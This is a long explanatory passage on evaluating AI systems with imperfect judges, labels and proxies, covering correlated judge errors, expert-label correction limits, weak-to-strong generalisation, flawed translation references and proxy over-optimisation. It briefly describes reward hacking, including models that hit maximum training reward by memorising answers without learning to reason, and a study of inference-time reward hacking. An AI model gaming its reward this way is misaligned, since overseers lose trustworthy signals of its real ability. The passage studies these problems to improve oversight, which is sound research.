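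Goel and colleagues also tested whether a model's similarity to its judge affects the marks it receives. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its mark was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. These are only correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability. Similarity also mattered in training, where a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two differed more.

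Choosing a judge from another developer may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap comes from the product of the two error rates in the formula above, which a change of family doesn't affect, so the judge's accuracy matters more than which developer made it.

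Another remedy is a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges could push the figure past 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets the panel trailed its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

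*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even larger overlap, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the 80% judge from the earlier example chose the same wrong option as better systems 87% of the time when both were wrong, the three systems would score 93, 89 and 84%, so the ranking would still be reversed.

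Average correlations can also understate how often all models fail at once. In Chen's data, 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), but a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so the true rate of shared failure may be lower.

### What a high agreement rate guarantees

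Developers often defend a judge by quoting its agreement rate with experts, the fraction r of answers on which its verdict matches theirs, but this rate guarantees little about how well the judge ranks systems. If the judge is wrong on a fraction 1 − r of a system's answers, all in the same direction, the system's score is off by 1 − r. The errors might raise one system's score and lower another's, so the gap between the two can be off by 2(1 − r). Without knowing more about the errors, one can trust the ranking only of systems whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

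GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a test in which judges compare two chatbots' replies to the same prompt. That rate guarantees a correct ranking only for systems more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by three points or less, and guaranteeing their ranking would require an agreement rate of around 99% for every system under test.

This is a worst case, and a judge may do far better, but the agreement rate cannot show whether it does. On yes/no questions, the judge's verdict on any answer is correct exactly when the judge knows the right answer, so r is 80% in every column of the table above, whether the ranking is correct, nearly flat or reversed.

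A judge can agree with experts most of the time even when its verdicts carry no information. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves a random 95% of its answers agrees with the experts on 90.5% of them. The average score is also exactly right, but only by luck, and the same judge would give the wrong average for a system with any other accuracy.

### Correcting a judge with expert labels

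If the judge's bias differs from system to system, evaluators can measure it separately for each one. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining a large set of verdicts from the judge with a small set from experts. Suppose the judge approves 85% of 10,000 answers. Experts and the judge then both mark another 200 randomly chosen answers, and the experts' approval rate is 10 points higher than the judge's. Adding this difference to the original 85% gives a corrected estimate of 95%.

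In symbols, let s be the expert's verdict on an answer and s̃ the judge's, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The estimate is the mean of s̃ over N judged answers plus the mean of s − s̃ over n answers that both have marked. It is unbiased however bad the judge is. Its variance is

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n.

A large N makes the first term negligible, but the second shrinks only with more expert labels. When the judge is poor, the second term can exceed the variance of an estimate from the expert labels alone, so statisticians take a weighted average of that estimate and the one that uses the judge. With the best weights, using the judge never makes the estimate worse.

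The benefit then depends on c, the correlation between s and s̃ across answers, which is different from the correlation between errors. Even with unlimited free verdicts, n expert labels are equivalent to at most n/(1 − c²) expert labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can beat this under the same conditions. Their main theorem shows that c² is at most one half when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own accuracy, so the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels.

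The factor of two can be derived as follows. If the system's accuracy is b, someone who assumes that every answer is right will be wrong about 1 − b of them. A judge with an agreement rate of b or less is no more accurate than this assumption. The judge's verdicts divide the answers into two groups. Let R be the fraction of right answers in one group. The best single guess for every answer in that group is wrong at a rate equal to the smaller of R and 1 − R. The variance of the true scores in the group is R(1 − R), which is at least half that error rate because the larger of R and 1 − R is at least one half.

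Averaged over both groups, the variance that remains after seeing the judge's verdicts is thus at least (1 − b)/2, compared with b(1 − b) before seeing them. The judge leaves at least 1/(2b) of the original variance, so it increases the value of expert labels by a factor of at most 2b, which is never more than two.

The gain is usually smaller. For the 80% judge and the 90% system, 1,000 expert labels are equivalent to about 1,200 if the judge's and system's errors are independent, and to 1,012 if the system is right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues showed that the gain in this second, nested case can never exceed a factor of 1.125.

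They then computed the best possible factor for real models. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The factor was below two, often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3 70B, a weaker model to which the theorem need not apply. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single best answer helped somewhat. With Llama-3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

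On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters of six chatbots, the factor was close to two for some systems but below two for all of them. The theorem does not explain this result for most systems. A chatbot's score there is its win rate, and a judge with 85% agreement meets the theorem's condition only for a chatbot that wins at least 85% of its comparisons. If a chatbot wins half its comparisons and the judge's errors are evenly split between wins and losses, c is 2r − 1, or 0.7, and the factor is 1.96. A judge would need about 97% agreement to multiply the value of the labels by ten.

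The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample of answers, that each verdict is either right or wrong, that the method is unbiased, and that it treats the judge as a black box without using the content of the questions. Choosing the sample more cleverly might help, since a judge that is weaker overall can still be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked this across MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama-3.1 405B, the factor did not exceed two in any subject.

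The most important assumption is that the judge is no more accurate than the system. This is reasonable when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, but many answers are easier to check than to find. A judge that makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system can multiply the value of expert labels by up to 2/ε, so halving the judge's mistakes from the system's level raises the limit from two to four. Debate between two systems is one attempt to make answers easier to judge. The limit also applies to human judges, such as crowdworkers who know less than the system they are marking.

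### Methods that accept some bias

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, and an estimate with a small bias can still be closer to the truth on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its method estimates the system's failure rate together with how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags good answers by mistake. It uses the expert labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates and keeps the estimate within that range. This restriction reduces the variance, but it biases the result if the range misses the true value.

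The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when expert labels were scarce. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. This is useful, but an evaluator still needs roughly as many expert labels as before.

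An older approach corrects the score from the judge's error rates directly. If the judge approves a fraction p of right answers and rejects a fraction q of wrong ones, and its average score is m, the true accuracy is

(m + q − 1) / (p + q − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which compares such corrections with prediction-powered inference, notes that medical researchers use them to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected judge can give a less variable estimate than experts alone for some values of p, q and the true accuracy. However, the formula can magnify sampling error when a system has overtaken its judge. For the 80% judge and a 90% system that is right wherever the judge is, p is 8/9 and q is zero. The denominator is then −1/9, which multiplies any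 sampling error in m by nine.

### Removing a known bias

Even when a judge's bias has a visible cause, such as a preference for long answers, it cannot be estimated from the judge's own comparisons and subtracted without further information, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. In the usual model, an answer's apparent quality is θ + cx, where θ is its true quality, x is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's preference for wordiness. The chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference in their apparent quality. Adding any amount to the θ of every wordy answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves all the predictions unchanged, so collecting more comparisons cannot show whether the judge likes wordy answers or the wordy answers are better.

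Programs that report a corrected ranking rely on an assumption, typically that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues suggest testing that assumption on a few trusted labels, or showing the judge the same content in terse and wordy versions, which does separate θ from c. In their experiments with 15 judges, correction substantially improved how well five cheap, biased judges picked the best five of 30 answers. It made no difference for the leading models, which did not have the bias.

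Instructing a judge to ignore presentation can also make it miss real differences in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared pairs of answers in which one had citations or source labels. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 preferred the slightly worse answer with citations in 50.5% of cases in one set. Strict instructions cut this to zero, and the judges still recognised plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time. But they also began to declare ties between answers of moderately different quality, where two human annotators had nearly always preferred the same one. Most of the lost discriminative power came back when one call to the model removed the citations and a separate call compared what remained.

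Without expert labels, an evaluator can still detect some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look like correct verdicts. Models trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so the check detects very few of their shared errors.

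### The shelf life of a trained judge

Developers often train a judge specifically for the task, using answers from the models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such judges when stronger models arrive. Their main dataset, DeepScaleR, contains 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17 to 26% of the problems per attempt, and the stronger ones 42 to 50%.

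Each comparison paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, both written by the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising which model wrote each solution. The judge had to pick the correct solution in both orders of presentation, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. The test comparisons for weak and strong models used the same problems, none of which had appeared in training.

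Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges with three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate explanations that led to the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour such explanations over ones that led to the wrong verdict. The third recipe combines the two. The first number in each cell of the table is the change in percentage points when a judge trained on weak models' solutions went from judging weak solutions to judging strong ones. The second is the gain on strong solutions from training on strong solutions instead.

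| Judge | No training | SFT | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.1, +0.3 | −5.5, +7.0 | −3.2, +4.0 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −4.0, +2.0 | −1.6, +4.3 | −3.5, +7.6 |
| Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −0.9, +1.1 | −3.2, +4.4 | −6.2, +5.9 |

The judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across the nine combinations of model and recipe, and retraining helped in every one. The drops were smaller on MMLU-Pro, at 0.1 to 1.8 points. The trained judges still did better than guessing in every case, so their signal weakened without reversing.

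The design cannot separate two explanations for the drop. Strong models' mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, or they may look unfamiliar to a judge trained on weaker models' mistakes. The untrained judges lost 3.5 points on average, almost the same as the 3.6 points lost by the trained ones, which supports the first explanation. But the retrained judges were more accurate on strong solutions than on weak ones in eight of nine cases. This supports the second explanation, because it would be odd if strong solutions were simply harder to judge. Both effects are probably present, in unknown proportions.

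Unfamiliar problems often reduced judges' accuracy more than stronger solutions did. They were up to 10.2 points less accurate on problems they had not seen in training than on new solutions to problems they had seen.

Retraining needs correct verdicts on the stronger models' work. In this experiment, an answer key provided these verdicts, so nobody had to be better at mathematics than the models under test. Without a key, the verdicts have to come from experts or a better judge.

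## When the system overtakes its reference answers

Reference answers often come from people or models that make mistakes, and a system can become more accurate than its references. Developers train systems to reproduce reference labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", or score a system's texts by how closely they resemble texts that people wrote. Either way, an exact copy of the references gets the highest score. If 80% of the labels in a file are right, a system that copies them all is also 80% right. A system that corrects the wrong labels gets a lower score, as it would from a judge that marks by its own answers.

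Systems trained on flawed labels often become more accurate than the labels, because training rarely reproduces them exactly. How much more accurate they become depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn.

### Random and patterned mistakes

Suppose a clerk labels 10,000 emails as spam or not spam and gets 20% of them wrong. In the first case, the errors are random. In the second, the clerk marks every newsletter as spam and labels everything else correctly. Newsletters make up 20% of the emails, and none of them is really spam. The table shows how two filters would score on new emails that the same clerk labelled.

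| Filter | True accuracy | Agreement with labels, random slips | Agreement with labels, newsletter mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Marks newsletters as spam, otherwise right | 80% | 68% | 100% |

Nothing in an email predicts a random slip, so no filter can agree with more than 80% of those labels, and only the perfect filter reaches 80%. More labels also help, since a filter that follows the majority of five labels on similar emails is right 94% of the time, and with eleven labels this rises to 99%. With the newsletter mistake, training favours the worse filter, and more labels only make the clerk's rule easier to learn.

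Experiments on images support this. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from data with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. The networks still learned the task when the noise favoured particular wrong digits, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any other. The newsletter labels don't meet that condition, because newsletters are only ever given the wrong label.

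Annotators' mistakes tend to have patterns. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that they make more errors on misleading or ambiguous images, and that these errors do more harm in training than the same number of artificial ones. Networks also tend to fit the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so the length of training affects how many errors they learn.

Combining reference answers from different sources can break up their patterns of error. *Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models that outplay the people whose games they were trained to imitate. Always choosing the model's most probable move works like a majority vote among the players. The others' better moves can then outweigh one player's habitual blunder, but only if the players make different mistakes.

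### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a model is trained on labels from a less capable one. They wanted to understand how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used the weaker model to represent the people.

The experiment has three steps. The researchers train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then train a stronger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

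PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is accuracy measured against correct labels. A PGR of zero means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In a small image experiment, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student had gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42%.

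The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the gain varied greatly by task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
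| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT replies | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels, which still left a large gap |

The confidence method rewards the student model for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. It slightly reduced the performance of smaller student models. Results were worst on the preference task, which is used to build reward models, where developers most need a signal that remains useful as the system improves.

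With unlimited data, a student that fit the weak labels perfectly would imitate its supervisor exactly and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this with limited data too. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the student had seen every example once. On the language datasets, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Finding that point requires the true labels. Stopping where the student best matched the weak labels gave only about a third of that improvement.

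Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. To see whether the kind of error mattered, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one experiment with simple classifiers, the supervisor used only features that the student also had. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

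A more extreme test added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence method.

This matters for human supervision because future models may be much better at predicting people's mistakes than these students were at predicting a small model's. The experiments may also have been too easy because the strong models had already read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

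### What later work has added

Later theory explains why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the supervisor's squared error into a part that the student can represent, E₁, and a part that it cannot, E₂. For a simple linear student,

supervisor's error = E₁ + E₂, and student's error = A + E₁,

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor only when E₂ is larger than A. A filter that cannot tell newsletters from other mail, for instance, cannot learn the clerk's rule about them. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

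Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data are not always enough to determine which case applies. They construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and resulting students, but a given supervisor's student is better than the supervisor in one and worse in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels. The number needed depends on the differences between supervisors that remain unresolved, not on the size of the student.

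Goel and colleagues asked how a student model with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. They answered that each model has knowledge the other lacks, which fits their finding that students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves.

A student can outperform its supervisor without being the more capable model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a student and supervisor of the same linear form, trained by the same rule. The student learns too little from too few of the supervisor's labels, and under some conditions too many make it inherit the supervisor's noise, so it outperforms the supervisor only with an intermediate number. They cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more of the supervisor's labels eventually eliminated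 the gain.

Even unlimited labels are not always enough for the student to outperform its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers a supervisor that relies partly on misleading cues, such as pasture in pictures of cows and desert in pictures of camels. If unusual pictures, such as cows in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's and the student's training data, the student always outperforms the supervisor with enough labels. If they are more common in one set than in the other, the student may never match the supervisor. In the paper's experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped considerably.

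A reward model's gains over its supervisor can also shrink or disappear when the data changes. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students on one set of preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind. One student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on the dataset it had trained on, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another. Their remedy penalises the student when its internal representations drift too far from those it had before training. It gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student was still 2.61 points less accurate than its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

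Researchers have also tried discarding bad labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to learn which labels to trust, since a supervisor can be confident and wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the student's prior knowledge seems to matter most. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models learned from noisy rewards if their written reasoning already supported their answers. Other models quickly reached the maximum training reward by memorising answers and did not improve on new problems. They did improve when they were first trained on worked examples of reasoning.

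In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to search for better ways to train a student model with four billion parameters using a supervisor with half a billion. On a chat preference task, two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days.

However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a PGR calculated from the correct labels. Someone supervising a model beyond human ability would have no such score to guide the search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method achieved a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, while their second-best achieved 75% on mathematics and made the coding results worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a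 full-scale commercial model, and it gained half a point, within the noise. They had tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so a better version might still work.

The evidence shows that a student can often outperform its supervisor, on some tasks by a wide margin. But nobody can yet reliably tell from the weak labels alone whether it has done so, when to stop training, or which method to use.

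### Human texts as references

A label that differs from a correct reference is wrong, but a text that differs from one may only be worded differently. Suppose the reference translation is "The minister resigned on Monday". The correct translation "On Monday the minister stepped down" shares two of its five pairs of neighbouring words with the reference, while the incorrect "The minister resigned on Sunday" shares three of its four pairs. A metric that counts shared word pairs therefore ranks the wrong translation higher.

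Scoring a translation by the words it shares with a reference penalises good translations that are worded differently. This was a limited problem while most machine translations were poor, because bad translations shared even fewer words with the reference than good ones did. The problem grows as systems approach the quality of the reference, because more of the remaining differences are matters of wording or mistakes in the reference.

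Researchers disagree about when machines caught up with human translators. A 2018 study by Hassan and colleagues reported that machine translation of Chinese news into English was as good as professional work. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues attributed that result to weaknesses in the evaluation and found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations. The ratings depended on who the raters were, whether they saw the surrounding text and how the reference translations were produced.

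In the 2019 WMT translation contest, one system tied with the human translator from English to Russian and beat the translator between English and German in both directions. Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level*, checked 540 passages per direction. Raters compared each translation with the source, so they could rate the reference as if it were another system's output. From English to Russian, the system was less reliable than the human even though they tied on average. It did poorly on 12 passages that the human translated acceptably, and the reverse never happened.

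References have since lost their lead in the contest's own data. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) reported problems with bad references in some language pairs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared several years of WMT results in which annotators had marked errors in both the references and the machine translations. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Two references for English to German came 6th and 9th out of 19. Across all the pairs, 19% to 87% of reference passages contained at least one marked error.

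A reference translation may rank low because the translator was careless or because the system is excellent. Either way, a system loses points on a similarity metric when it fixes the reference's mistakes. Developers who use the metric only to compare systems miss real improvements, and those who train a system to resemble references it already surpasses may make it worse.

The same concern applies to summaries. Language models that follow instructions write more freely than systems trained to imitate a particular set of summaries, so a good summary may differ considerably from the reference. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) cites 2022 work by Goyal and colleagues for the growing worry that word-overlap scores such as ROUGE are unsuitable for evaluating these models.

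### Better references, or none

One response is to improve the references. Freitag and colleagues proposed building new ones from the contest's machine translations and people's error ratings of those translations. According to *Evaluating Automatic Metrics* (2024), good synthetic references could bring metrics closer to human judgement than the original human references. But the new references are still a fixed target, so once systems surpass them, people have to rate translations again to find better ones. Using several references per passage allows for more wordings, but each reference can still contain mistakes.

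Another response is to use a metric that measures more than word overlap. Learned metrics, which are models trained on human ratings of translations, seem to depend more on meaning. Kim and colleagues scored the same translations against deliberately spoiled references. The learned metric MetricX fell by only 0.8 points on its scale when they replaced a reference with a translation into a third language, but by 7.1 points when they replaced it with a neighbouring sentence in the right language. The overlap metric chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, fell sharply in both cases.

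Some of their other results are harder to interpret. Swapping names in the references raised chrF by an average of 43 points for unchanged translations. A few different names should barely affect a count of shared characters, so that figure may reflect how the researchers built the test. They also took 288 human-translated passages with no marked errors and scored them against a second reference. The average chrF score was 59.9 where the second reference was clean and 52.2 where it had errors. But a metric that uses no reference also gave lower scores to the passages whose second reference had errors, so those passages may simply have been harder.

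Metrics that need no reference avoid its mistakes, but those trained on human ratings depend on the raters instead. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of a metric that does use references, and found that training on human ratings made it less sensitive to poor ones. But if raters consistently overlook some kind of mistake, a metric trained on their ratings can learn to overlook it too.

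Human ratings may also be reaching their limit as a test of metrics. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human annotators alongside metrics, using the standard comparison of agreement with other human judgements. The best metrics often ranked level with the annotators or above them. A metric can also score well by reproducing the raters' habits, so this does not prove that the metrics judge translations better than people do. Proietti and colleagues therefore asked whether researchers can still reliably measure improvements in translation metrics. When two metrics both agree with the ratings more closely than another person would, researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a further gain in agreement reflects better judgement or closer imitation.

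## When the proxy leaves out part of what matters

Optimising a proxy can make things worse because of what it leaves out, even if it measures everything it covers without error. Suppose a school rewards teachers for their pupils' scores on a perfect reading test. Lesson time is limited, so once teachers have used up any idle time, teaching more reading means teaching less arithmetic. That may be worthwhile while pupils read badly, but the school keeps rewarding gains in reading even after the lost arithmetic matters more. From then on, reading scores keep rising while the pupils' education as a whole gets worse.

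### Why unmentioned features fall to their lowest value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this problem. A state of the world is a list of n features, such as reading and arithmetic. True utility depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the rest unmentioned. Increasing any feature raises true utility, and increasing a mentioned feature also raises the proxy. But every increase uses resources, the total used has to stay within a budget, and each feature has a minimum it cannot fall below.

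An optimiser moves the world through states that stay within a resource limit until the proxy is as close as possible to the highest value that limit allows. The model includes no other assumptions about the route and no limit on the optimiser's skill or persistence.

The first theorem is that if this process settles in some state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor there. If arithmetic were still above its floor, the optimiser could cut it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by using the freed budget to improve reading. The state would therefore not maximise the proxy, and the process would not have settled there.

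True utility does not appear in the proof. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth points out that the proof therefore also covers a proxy whose only link to the goal is a past correlation, the kind *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, as it eventually did with every other pair of features. For example, a site that starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6 has a utility of 16. If no feature can fall below zero, fully optimising the proxy takes the site to 7.07, 7.07, 0 and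 0, a total of 14.1, compared with a best possible total of 20.

### A worked example

Neth gives a smaller example with two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. True utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64.

The table follows an optimiser that raises x steadily and cuts y only when the budget forces it to.

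| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Utility | Starting from (2, 2) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Budget used up | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Utility rises while there is slack in the budget, because x grows without reducing y. After that, a small gain in x reduces y by 2^(x−y) times as much. This ratio is 1.5 at (3.58, 3), 4 at (4, 2) and 19 at the end, so gaining the last quarter of a unit of x reduces y by two units.

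Both routes involve over-optimisation, since utility peaks and then falls, but only the first ends with lower utility than it started with. With the same proxy, the route from (2, 2) ends slightly above its starting utility, although stopping earlier would have been much better.

An optimiser that took another route could lower utility from its first step, or lower and raise it several times. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for some selection methods, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. In experiments with learned reward models, true reward often rises and then falls.

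### Omission without a trade-off

Selecting on a proxy that leaves out a feature can still raise true quality. Suppose true quality is x + y, the proxy measures only x, and the two vary independently with equal spread across a pool of candidates. The proxy is then just a noisy measure of true quality, correlating with it at 0.71 and ranking three pairs in four correctly. Choosing the best of 100 candidates by x gains 2.5 standard deviations of x and leaves y at its average, so true quality rises.

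Now let y change by b, on average, for each extra unit of x. True quality then changes by 1 + b. If b is −0.5, selecting on x still helps, though half as much as when b is 0. It does harm only when b is below −1, as it is in Neth's example once the budget is used up. So even if a developer knows that a proxy ignores something important, whether optimising the proxy will do harm depends on how much the ignored feature falls for each unit the score rises.

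Optimising a proxy that omits a feature that takes resources to provide keeps reducing that feature, whereas a proxy that gives all the best outputs the same score, such as the essay checklist, does not favour any of them over the others.

### When the outcome must get worse

The first theorem shows where the unmentioned features end up, but not that this is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem adds a condition called compactness. For every level of utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy the budget must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that exceeds the budget or has low utility. The condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any given level, if the floor of an unmentioned feature is low enough.

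Neth's example meets this condition. If the floor for y were −10 instead of 0, optimising the same proxy would lower y by ten more units to gain another 0.07 of x, and utility would end at about −5.7.

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on how low the floor is. The start at (2, 2) satisfies compactness, but full optimisation still improves on it because y cannot fall below zero.

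The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If no state is worse than −100, then every state within the budget has a utility of at least −100. The set of these states is unbounded, because the condition does not include the floors and a feature can fall forever without exceeding the budget. Yet a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. From (3, 3), utility still rises from 0.998 to 0.999 and then falls to 0.986, even though the compactness condition is not met.

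Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. Full optimisation of the proxy puts all unmentioned features at their floors, so it cannot reach such a state. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Under this condition, full optimisation leaves the world worse than it was at the start.

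In Neth's example, the best state with y at zero has a utility of 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds from (3, 3), where utility is 6, and fails from (2, 2), where it is 4. The proxy does no harm in the last row of the table, where true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y and the budget is x + y ≤ 5.

| Case | True utility, start to end | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
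| x + y, from (3, 3) | 6 to 4.25 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| x + y, from (2, 2) | 4 to 4.25 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Utility between 0 and 1, from (3, 3) | 0.998 to 0.986 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| x + 2y with proxy y, from (2, 2) | 6 to 10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the last case, reducing x to zero is right, because each unit of x given up yields a unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

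Only Actual Balance identifies the cases that end worse than they began. This is partly because it nearly assumes the conclusion, but it is still a useful test. A university department that counts publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for having no significant ones. If not, and its current papers have some significance, maximising the count will do harm.

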